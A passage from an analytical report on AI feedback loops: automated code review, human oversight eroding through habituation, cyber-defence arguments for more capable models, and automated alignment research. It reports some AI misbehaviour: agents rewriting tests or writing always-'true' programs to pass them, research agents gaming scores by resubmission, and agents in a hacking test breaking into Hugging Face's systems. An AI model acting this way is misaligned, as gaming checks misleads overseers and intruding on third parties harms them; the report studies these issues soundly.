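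For much everyday software, nobody could write a complete formal statement of what it should do. A program can prove that a payment never leaves an account below zero, but not that customers will understand the payment page.

### When a response without AI holds

Responses last longer if they don't depend on AI being bad at something. CAPTCHAs failed for that reason, and penalties for invented references probably will too. A room without phones, a ban on memory errors and a fixed pause in trading work just as well against a more capable AI, if nobody finds a way round them.

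Refusing work is effective only when it removes the need. If arXiv turns away an author's third paper, the author has to wait, but science usually loses little. A flaw in curl remains even if the maintainers turn away the report, and an attacker may find it. To meet a contest need, the defender usually has to remove the weakness or make it useless to an attacker.

Limits per person also require a way to stop one person from posing as many. An employer can easily do this for its own staff, but a website open to anyone may need an identity check that some honest users can't or won't complete.

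Fixed checks work only if people can say in advance exactly what counts as correct. When they can, using AI to meet a need doesn't have to create a need for more AI. If a company has AI translate an old C program into Rust, for example, the compiler can rule out most memory errors without another AI looking for them, although someone still has to test that the new program does what the old one did.

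## Are people being excluded from these loops?

Even where people or fixed rules could meet a need, an organisation may choose AI, and the people who used to do the work may lose their part in it. They can lose it in four ways, each of which needs its own measure:

- Working time: the hours people spend on the work.
- Share of decisions: the fraction of decisions that a person makes or at least examines.
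- Understanding: whether the people responsible know enough to explain a result, or to repair it when it goes wrong.
- Power to stop: whether people can halt the process and manage without it.

These can move in opposite directions. At the company He and colleagues studied, which had set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. For every 1,000 pull requests the company used to handle, that works out roughly as follows:

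| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Reviewed by a person | 890 | 2,110 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 110 | 990 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and probably spent more time reviewing in total. But the number of changes that no person looked at rose ninefold.

### The argument for exclusion

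Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in one role after another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a set of proposals on AI and national security, describe a similar process under the heading "self-reinforcing dependence". Their shared reasoning has five premises:

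1. AI raises the volume or speed of work.
2. People become the slowest step.
3. Competition penalises slow steps.
4. Organisations therefore remove people.
5. Returning is hard, because skills and systems have changed in the meantime.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to face "a significant competitive disadvantage". Hendrycks and colleagues write that once AI sets the tempo, "still more AI is required simply to keep pace". They compare the end state to a power grid, which a country can't switch off without immense harm.

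The arguments in both texts are based on incentives, not on measurements of how far any organisation has gone through the sequence. An organisation can also leave partway through. When review became the slowest step at most of the firms Chen and Stratton studied, those firms put more human labour into it.

### Are people the slowest step?

AI has raised the volume of code, job applications and vulnerability reports, and people often can't keep up. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an extreme case at OpenAI, where a team built an internal product entirely with Codex, the company's coding agent. In five months the team, which grew from three engineers to seven, produced about a million lines of code and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. People's capacity to test the product became the bottleneck. Engineers may review pull requests but don't have to, and agents now do almost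 all the reviewing.

If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, a million lines would take about 3,300 hours, or four people reading full-time for five months. The original three engineers couldn't have done it, and even a team of seven would have spent more than half its working time on it. OpenAI could have hired readers, so the obstacle was the volume and cost of the reading rather than people's ability to do it.

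Human decision-making isn't always the slowest step, though. If a hospital is slow to install a security patch because it can't restart its servers, taking people out of the decision would barely shorten the wait.

### Does competition penalise human review?

Competition is hard to escape when an opponent can exploit a slow response immediately, as in high-frequency trading or an attack on a bank. The evidence that it is this hard to escape in code review is much weaker. Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than they had before AI, and 13% felt it less often. But that pressure came from colleagues and managers, and one interviewee mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week. At the company He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer had set the target.

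Those managers may have been responding to rival firms or to what they had read about them. Nobody can tell from these studies whether a company that keeps human review loses customers. To find out, researchers would have to spend several years following similar companies with different review rules. Customers also punish failures, so a company that sells security software could lose more from one serious flaw than from a month's delay.

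### Software made without human review

StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, has removed human review of code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out two rules for the company's AI team: people must not write code, and they must not review it. McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

Ordinary tests soon proved inadequate, because an agent can pass a narrow test by writing a program that always answers "true", or by rewriting the test. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", descriptions of what a user should be able to do, and often kept them separate from the code. AI judges what fraction of attempts at these scenarios would probably satisfy a user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built imitations of Slack, Jira and other services that its software must work with.

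This is a serious replacement for review, but McCarthy gives no figures for defects, outages or security flaws. The method also looks expensive. McCarthy suggests that teams spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, or $250,000 over 250 working days. Many engineers earn less than that, so the approach is worth the money only if it produces far more than a second engineer would.

Lopopolo reports that hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product, and the team estimates that building it took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have. Lopopolo also admits that nobody knows whether code written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years. The admission is more persuasive than the estimate because OpenAI sells Codex.

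Meta has removed people from only some reviews. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves changes with low estimated risk and sends the rest to human reviewers. It has approved hundreds of thousands of changes, and engineers later reversed these a third as often as other changes. That comparison would favour RADAR even if its reviewing were useless, because it handles the changes least likely to cause trouble. Meta also saw no worse results when it relaxed the limit from roughly the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, which is more informative.

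He and colleagues also found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones as human review declined. Many defects don't lead to a reversal, and some problems take years to appear. Still, companies seem able to stop reviewing many routine changes by hand without a sudden drop in quality.

The people at these companies have mostly changed roles. StrongDM's engineers specify what the software should do, while OpenAI's engineers set priorities, turn users' complaints into requirements and check the outcome. *Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) describes a developer who works the same way, refusing to read any code but writing the requirements and personally trying out the finished program. Martin concedes that teams lose the shared knowledge that code review used to spread.

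A change of role can also leave nobody answerable for the details. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach disrupts how people assign responsibility for software, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. If a flaw lets an intruder into a customer's network, StrongDM may well be liable, but none of its engineers will have examined the faulty code.

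### Rules that keep people involved

Some organisations have instead kept people responsible for AI output. In August 2026, Debian's developers voted on eight proposals about AI. A ban on AI-written contributions needed a three-to-one majority and lost by 257 votes to 144. The winning proposal, set out in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and they are responsible for the result.

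The resolution requires less than the rule that Newman and colleagues attribute to both Debian and OWASP, that a human must review every pull request. It allows the person who asked for the AI's work to be its only reviewer. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* acknowledges that, in practice, many developers let agents run with automatic acceptance and very little oversight.

These rules show that removing people is a choice. Debian has no shareholders and no sales to lose, and its users value stability over speed, so it can tolerate slow steps better than most companies can. But even Debian can't make its volunteers read carefully. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that the resolution depends on human review, which is one of the first things to fail as volume rises.

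### Approval without understanding

A person can approve every decision and still have almost no influence over them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that today's agents encourage this, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent repeatedly asks its user for permission, and because the requests are nearly always harmless, the user stops reading them. The user also has to follow a long record of plans, tool use and intermediate results, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read.

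One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. An AI's errors can therefore get through even if a doctor signs every report.

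Something similar may be happening in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written pull requests in open-source projects during 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share in which reviewers approved the pull request rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' experience to 0.79 in the last.

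Reviewers didn't become more lenient overall, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, as all four main agents they studied received updates that year. The drop in comments is consistent with both explanations, because better code gives careful reviewers less to comment on.

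He and colleagues' data are also mixed. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. But among pull requests by the same author in the same month, reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on those labelled as AI-written. This looks more like reviewers having too much to read than approving AI's work uncritically.

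Planted faults could test how attentive human reviewers are, as well as testing AI reviewers. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether the screeners notice. A software company could do the same by planting faults in AI-written code. It could then compare how often the faults are caught by reviewers who are new to such code and by those who have approved hundreds of AI-written changes.

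Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback, so Mitchell and colleagues worry that if people carelessly approve faulty work, the next model may learn that such work is acceptable. That model would need closer checking, but by then people would have got out of the habit of checking carefully.

### Can people take the work back?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But handling a failure takes more skill than routine work, and people who no longer do the routine work get little practice. As automation improves, failures become rarer and operators become less prepared to handle them.

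Some direct evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. If AI use caused the rest, it weakened the doctors' own ability to spot growths within a few months.

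Beginners may never acquire the skill. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2026, Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with AI help. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Newman and colleagues found that half of developers considered code review less valuable than before for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed. The Debian developers who wanted a ban argued that newcomers who depend on AI won't learn enough to replace volunteers who burn out.

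Skills can also decline before AI is able to do the work. If a company expects AI to take over a job in five years, it has less reason to train people for it now, and students have less reason to learn it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment." The resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. The mechanism is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show how large the effect is.

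Practice can slow the loss of skill. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often for this reason. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and reserve work that maintains their skills. This takes time, so a firm under pressure to go faster will be tempted to skip it. AI can also bring people back to a skill, as at the company He and colleagues studied, where managers returned to hands-on coding.

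Even skilled people may be unable to take work back from automated systems if there is too much of it. During the 2010 flash crash, firms that went back to trading by hand could follow only a few stocks. At He and colleagues' company, people would have to write about 1,210 commented reviews for every 650 they write now to restore the old rate of written comments at the new volume, or the company would have to cut its pull requests by 46%. Either change would hurt, but the company could make it within months, and it would be far less drastic than switching off a power grid.

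The power-grid comparison also conflates dependence with loss of control. People depend heavily on electricity, yet engineers can disconnect part of a grid and hospitals keep generators. An organisation that relies on AI can retain the ability to stop using it if it pays for a fallback. The danger is that it won't, because a fallback seems wasteful until it is needed.

### New tasks for people

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer the best-known reason to doubt that automation permanently excludes people. They argue that it displaces workers from some tasks, while technological change also creates new ones in which people have an advantage. In US data, they found that the two effects roughly balanced for four decades after 1947, but that displacement has been considerably stronger since the late 1980s.

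AI loops have already created some new work for people. StrongDM's engineers write scenarios, and reviewers at other companies write down unwritten rules about their code so that agents can follow them. A bank hired contractors because of the large number of vulnerabilities. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% of developers said they now put more effort into checking that a pull request addresses the right problem.

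Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may take the new tasks too. Earlier machines did particular jobs, such as weaving or arithmetic, and displaced workers could move to more complex ones. A technology that can do almost any mental work would leave them no obvious jobs to move to.

In a small example from OpenAI's experiment, agents copied bad patterns already in the code. This created a new task for the engineers, who spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up. Within the project's first five months, the team had written its standards down as rules and given most of the cleaning to other agents. People can review most of the resulting changes in under a minute.

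How long people keep each new task matters as much as how many new tasks appear. If AI use creates ten kinds of human task a year and each lasts 20 years before AI takes it over, about 200 will exist at any time. If each lasts six months, there will be five. At that rate, AI use would have to create 400 a year to maintain 200.

Some tasks should stay with humans for longer because people want a person to do them, regardless of what AI can do. A customer may want a named engineer to answer for a payment system, and a court may require one. Deciding what to build also depends on someone's preferences, which an AI can guess at but can't replace. However, these roles could employ far fewer people than the work they replace, and a person who answers for a system without understanding it provides little protection.

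### Where people have lost ground

People's share of decisions has changed more clearly than the other measures. It has fallen in spam filtering and very fast trading, where machines now make nearly all individual decisions, and in code review at companies such as Meta and the one He and colleagues studied. This decline doesn't always matter. Few people would want to sort their own spam again, and the code changes that RADAR approves are the ones that least need a human reader.

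People spend almost no time sorting spam anymore, but at many software companies they spend more time reviewing code than before, at least for now. The evidence on reviewing hours does not show that AI loops have pushed large numbers of people out of work.

Understanding has probably declined in some places. The colonoscopy study and the programming experiment are the best evidence, because they tested what people could do without AI. The evidence on code review is mainly opinion, and developers were almost evenly split on whether reviewing code had become less useful for understanding their codebase. The survey also provides little evidence about the next generation, since only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-written code arrived.

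None of these studies tested whether people could stop the loops. That probably depends on which kind of need drives the loop. A company that stops its own coding agents loses only output, but a bank that switches off its automated defences may be robbed. Companies could test their ability to stop by turning the agents off for a day without warning staff, and recording which work stops, which work people can do by hand and how long they take to start.

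## Do these loops push developers to build more capable AI?

A bank that can't safely switch off its automated defences may still manage with the AI it already has. Running that AI more often only increases AI use, but the bank has a reason to want more capable AI if it needs something its existing model can't do however often it runs. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the bank's model can find 70 of them, and the thieves' model can find the same 70 and 20 more. However often the bank scans the program with its model, the thieves would still have 20 flaws to exploit.

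Code review and job applications mostly call for more use. AI companies make the argument for more capability chiefly in cybersecurity, where it goes like this:

1. A developer builds a model that is better at hacking than any before it.
2. Other developers will soon have models as good, and some people will attack with them.
3. Defenders therefore need a model at least as good, and they need it first.
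4. The developer should get its model to defenders quickly, and stay ahead by building the next one.

The last step of the argument combines two conclusions, that defenders should get an existing model and that developers should build the next one. The first only spreads the use of that model, while the second raises capability and brings the argument back to its first step.

### What the developers say

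Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) makes the danger from one model an argument for building later ones. The model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers' models to have similar abilities before long, so it kept the model from the public and gave it to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also called the new abilities "another reason why the US and its allies must maintain a decisive lead" in AI.

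In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It gave this as a reason to work towards a general release as quickly as it safely could.

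The general release came a week later, but it did little for defenders. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two models are the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, hands requests for help with hacking or security to an older, weaker model. Only approved defenders get Mythos 5, which doesn't have those safeguards. The need for defence can explain Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which Anthropic may have released because customers want it for programming and research.

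OpenAI argues mainly for wider use of strong models. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) recommends giving them to many vetted defenders instead of a few, and says "Attackers will not wait." OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* calls it "very important the world adopts frontier cyber capabilities quickly". OpenAI also hopes to turn a temporary lead into a lasting defensive advantage. If that worked, defenders might not need a better model every few months.

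OpenAI has made one model more capable specifically for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. This is direct evidence that the need for defence can lead developers to make AI more capable, but the gain is small compared with what GPT-5.5 could already do, and OpenAI built GPT-5.5 for general use.

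### What a six-month lead is worth

The lead over open-weight models matters most. Anyone can download and run these models, and their developers can't monitor their use or withdraw them later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate that the best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity.

Other estimates are similar. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of about 5.7 months. The three estimates use different tests, so Epoch AI's slightly longer figure doesn't mean the lag has started growing again.

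If the lag is six to seven months, a defender with early access has roughly 180 to 210 days to find its flaws and get patches to users before any attacker can download an equally good model. Organisations take a median of 43 days to install a patch, so the defender would need to have it ready within about 140 to 170 days. That time is useful to a company with a security team, but it doesn't help a hospital whose scanner no longer has a manufacturer to patch it.

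Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker may therefore need only an open-weight model that is less capable than the one that found the flaw. A better model for defenders wouldn't close the gap between publishing a fix and users receiving it, but Firefox's developers could narrow that gap by publishing each fix later.

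Few defenders have had the lead so far. By June, Glasswing had about 200 members, or 0.1% of organisations if "hundreds of thousands" is given a low reading of 200,000. The members' patches protect many more people, because much of the world runs their software. Half a year is enough to fix a lot of software, so the measured lags suggest that Uren (2026) went too far in arguing, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight progress had already made it pointless to restrict access.

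Defenders need a more capable model every few months to keep their lead over attackers if open-weight developers keep advancing and nobody slows them down. If every developer stopped at the level of Mythos Preview, attackers would catch up in about half a year. By then, careful defenders would have fixed most of the flaws a model of that level can find, so they would lose their lead without losing much security. If developers instead build a more capable model, it will find flaws that nobody has fixed.

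The defensive case for building that model therefore depends on the claim that someone else would build it anyway. This is plausible for a single company, because its rivals follow closely, but it is a much weaker argument for the industry as a whole. A leading company may also be speeding up its followers. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, and Fable 5 includes safeguards against this. Blocking such copying preserves a company's lead without requiring it to build a more capable model.

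### When the danger slows development

The danger can also slow development, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's, while OpenAI secured its systems. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions for longer, and restarted the large run it had paused on 28 August.

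OpenAI also delayed Astra's release because the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that during the delay, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests. Many defenders had complained that AI models kept refusing legitimate work. They needed permission to use abilities the models already had, which OpenAI could provide without a new model.

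The delay was short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group that, according to Fortune (2026), included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. Governments can also slow deployment. A US export-control directive made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their launch, and the company later restored them.

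The need for defence has clearly changed who gets new models and when. The evidence that it has made developers build models faster is much weaker, and its best-documented effect on training so far is a pause.

### Red Queen races

Biologists have studied contests in which both sides keep improving and neither gets ahead. In 1973, Leigh Van Valen observed in the fossil record that older groups of organisms were no less likely to die out than younger ones. Van Valen proposed that a group's competitors, predators and parasites keep evolving, so the group has to keep adapting just to hold its position. This is called the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

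Richard Dawkins and John Krebs developed the idea of evolutionary arms races in 1979. They pointed out that one side may have much more at stake than the other. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so evolution puts more pressure on the rabbit. Even so, rabbits don't get faster without limit, because stronger legs take energy that could go into having young.

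The comparison with AI has a weakness, because fast rabbits pass on their speed to their offspring, while banks and thieves get their language models from developers who also sell to other customers, such as novelists and accountants. The contest between banks and thieves improves the models only if developers respond to it.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) created such a race between programs in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and altered the programs. In each round, the researchers searched for a program that could beat the winners of earlier rounds, then added it to the list of opponents.

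They first tried a single round against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the resulting specialists beat or tied with 283 of the programs. But each specialist on average beat or tied with only 28% of them, because it had adapted to one opponent.

Across 96 runs, the winners did increasingly well with more rounds against 317 human-written programs, most of which they had never faced. One evolved program beat 80% of the human-written ones. The winners' behaviour also changed less and less from round to round.

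Some of the apparent progress in such a race can be circular, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer of these cycles when each new program had to compete against as many as ten earlier winners instead of only the latest. A security team that tests its defences only against last month's attack could get stuck in a similar cycle.

The programs' skill carried over to new opponents, but the researchers didn't test it outside Core War. The language model itself didn't improve, since the researchers used the same GPT-4.1 mini throughout. In early trials, larger models didn't do significantly better. The race produced better programs through more AI use, without a more capable AI. A company could similarly have an existing model write better detection rules every week.

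Competition can make an AI more capable if developers train it on the results. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek over many millions of games. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get in. The researchers then retrained the agents on five other tasks that involved memory or moving objects. On three of them, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and ended up performing better than agents that had never played, though the advantage was modest.

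### AI that works on AI safety

Another loop occurs inside AI companies. More capable models need more alignment research, which is work on getting AI systems to behave as people intend. If AI can do some of that research, developers can build and release stronger models sooner, and those models need still more alignment research.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tried them out and shared the results. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several tests, so a method scored zero if any one test showed no improvement.

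The agents reduced all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had proposed solutions, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

That comparison favours the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that agents may not need much guidance on problems with clear scores.

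The agents also cheated in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Catching this required another AI to read the records of all 1,601 attempts, so AI already does part of the work of checking AI research.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated behaviour test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is the most relevant to the loop because developers would like each model to help align its successor. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's capability index. That is a gap of about a month, since Epoch AI has equated eight points with four months of progress.

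Alignment research is harder to automate where nobody can score the result. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to chance. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

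With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. A reader of the post *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the models had too few resources. The researchers and the models might both do better with more time. But other tests point to a similar weakness. In *rTaste* (2026), research agents were worse at judging their own proposed experiments than at proposing them. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals furthest below human papers on chance of success.

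Weak judgment matters because a developer may rely on the research when it decides whether to build the next model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI notice, leaving the developer wrongly confident that its model is safe. Chen and colleagues worry instead that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because some failures appear only in tasks that last for days. A developer that waited for alignment research would then build less capable models than it could.

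Baig and colleagues write that automating safety research might become necessary if automated AI development outpaces efforts to control its risks. This is a reason to use AI for safety research, but not yet a good reason to build more capable AI for it. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models available on other tasks but were not good judges of safety proposals.

### Revenue, rivalry and ambition

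Developers were making their models more capable long before defenders needed more capable AI. Research that The Decoder describes measures hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. Models could handle tasks that would take an expert about 30 seconds in 2019 and about three hours by early 2026. Nearly all of that growth came before Project Glasswing, so the need to defend against AI attacks can't have been its main cause.

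Revenue explains the push for more capable AI better than these loops do. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which customers will pay for whether or not anyone attacks them. Fable 5 costs twice as much as the company's previous flagship, according to *Behold Mythos!*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* promotes the model with examples of everyday tasks and a customer's praise for its creative work.

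Rivalry between companies is harder to separate from concern for defenders. OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of defenders a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* presents this as a race, but a company would have moved quickly whether it wanted to protect hospitals or win security customers. Governments also want a lead in AI for economic and military reasons, and Anthropic concedes with the phrase "another reason" that the case for a lead didn't start with cyberattacks.

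Even if all attacks stopped, many researchers would still want a stronger model to speed up their work. Anthropic reports, for example, that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its drug-design work about tenfold.

To show that the loops add anything to these motives, researchers would need to find decisions that those motives don't explain. They could look at the timing of training runs. If a company brought its next run forward when an open-weight model caught up with its own models at hacking, but not when one caught up at translation or video editing, defence would be a likely reason. Company records could show this, though outsiders rarely see them.

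Another test would compare how fast different skills have improved. If defensive need has an effect of its own, models should have improved faster at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at equally profitable skills since April 2026, when the danger became widely known. Researchers would have to separate this effect from gains in general coding ability, which also help models find and fix vulnerabilities. They would also have to subtract the delays the loop caused, because a loop that brought one training run forward by a week and held up another for two weeks would have slowed development.

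## Can demand for AI grow without human demand behind it?

Companies build stronger AI models mainly because customers pay for them, so human demand drives much of AI's growth today. Someone who says that AI could grow without it may mean any of three things:

- Triggering: AI systems, not people, set off most AI work.
- Influence: AI work serves wants that AI has shaped.
- Independence: AI work would continue even if no person wanted its results.

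Triggering and influence are both compatible with people ordering and paying for all the AI there is. Independence is not.

### Derived demand

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall used the term "derived demand" for demand that comes from demand for something else. People want houses, so builders hire plasterers. Few house-buyers hire plasterers themselves, but if people stopped wanting houses, builders would stop hiring plasterers.

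Much AI work is in the same position as the plasterers' work. Suppose a customer clicks "buy" in an online shop, and the shop's AI agents then exchange 50 messages about payment, stock and delivery. Machines triggered 50 of the 51 events, or 98%, but none of the 50 would have happened without the click. As in any loop with a gain below 1, the activity dies out once people stop making requests.

Sacra's *Anthropic*, a financial profile of the company, describes a larger case. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching biological datasets and used 210 million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. Anthropic wanted the search done, though the agents presumably triggered most of the individual steps. The cost was also small enough for a person to approve easily. Even at $50 per million tokens, the top price listed for Fable 5.1, it would have been $10,500.

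### Do wants count if production created them?

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that in rich countries, "wants are increasingly created by the process by which they are satisfied." He called this the dependence effect. People want what they see their neighbours have bought, and companies create further wants by advertising. Galbraith argued that if production creates the wants it satisfies, satisfying them is a poor reason to produce more, although economists usually give that reason.

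In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Friedrich Hayek accepted that production creates many wants, but denied that this makes them unimportant. He argued that people learn nearly all their wants from others, apart from food, shelter and sex. Nobody would want to read novels if nobody had written any, but few people would conclude from this that literature is worthless. He added that each producer is only one influence among many, so no producer can determine what people want.

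Hayek's answer to whether human demand drives AI seems sufficient. A manager who buys an AI reviewer because of an advertisement has still decided to buy it. Galbraith's argument is more relevant to whether the purchase does any good. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, agents increased the amount of code far more than finished work. Some of the extra reviewing therefore met a need that the agents had created, and customers got little more from it.

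AI does a lot of work that could shape what people want. Recommender systems, for example, choose which posts and advertisements people see. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that about half of Meta's share went to recommender systems. So Meta may have used around 5% of the world's AI computing power to choose what its users see.

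The effort that goes into recommending products doesn't show how much the recommendations influence demand. A recommender that shows running shoes to someone who was already about to buy some hasn't created a want. To measure the effect, a company would have to withhold recommendations from randomly chosen users and compare their purchases with those of other users over several months.

AI developers also advertise their own products. Anthropic ran an advertisement during the 2026 Super Bowl and committed an initial $100 million to training, support and joint marketing with its sales partners. But customers don't always accept what developers offer. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies objecting to the cost of AI, and one chief executive who thought some free models were just as good. Sacra cites a report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review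 software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. These examples fit Hayek's view that no single producer determines what people want.

### Ellul and Winner

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a stronger claim in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean every method that people have worked out rationally for efficiency, including ways of organising an office. He thought technique had become self-augmenting, meaning that it progresses almost without decisive human intervention. In his account, thousands of people make small improvements, each improvement makes others possible in unrelated fields, and technique creates problems that people then try to solve with more technique.

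This closely resembles an AI loop, but people carry out every step. Ellul discounted their choices because he thought people nearly always pick the most efficient method. They often do, but arXiv and Debian each chose a slower method to protect something other than efficiency. Debian requires contributors to understand the code that AI writes for them, and arXiv limits how many papers authors may submit.

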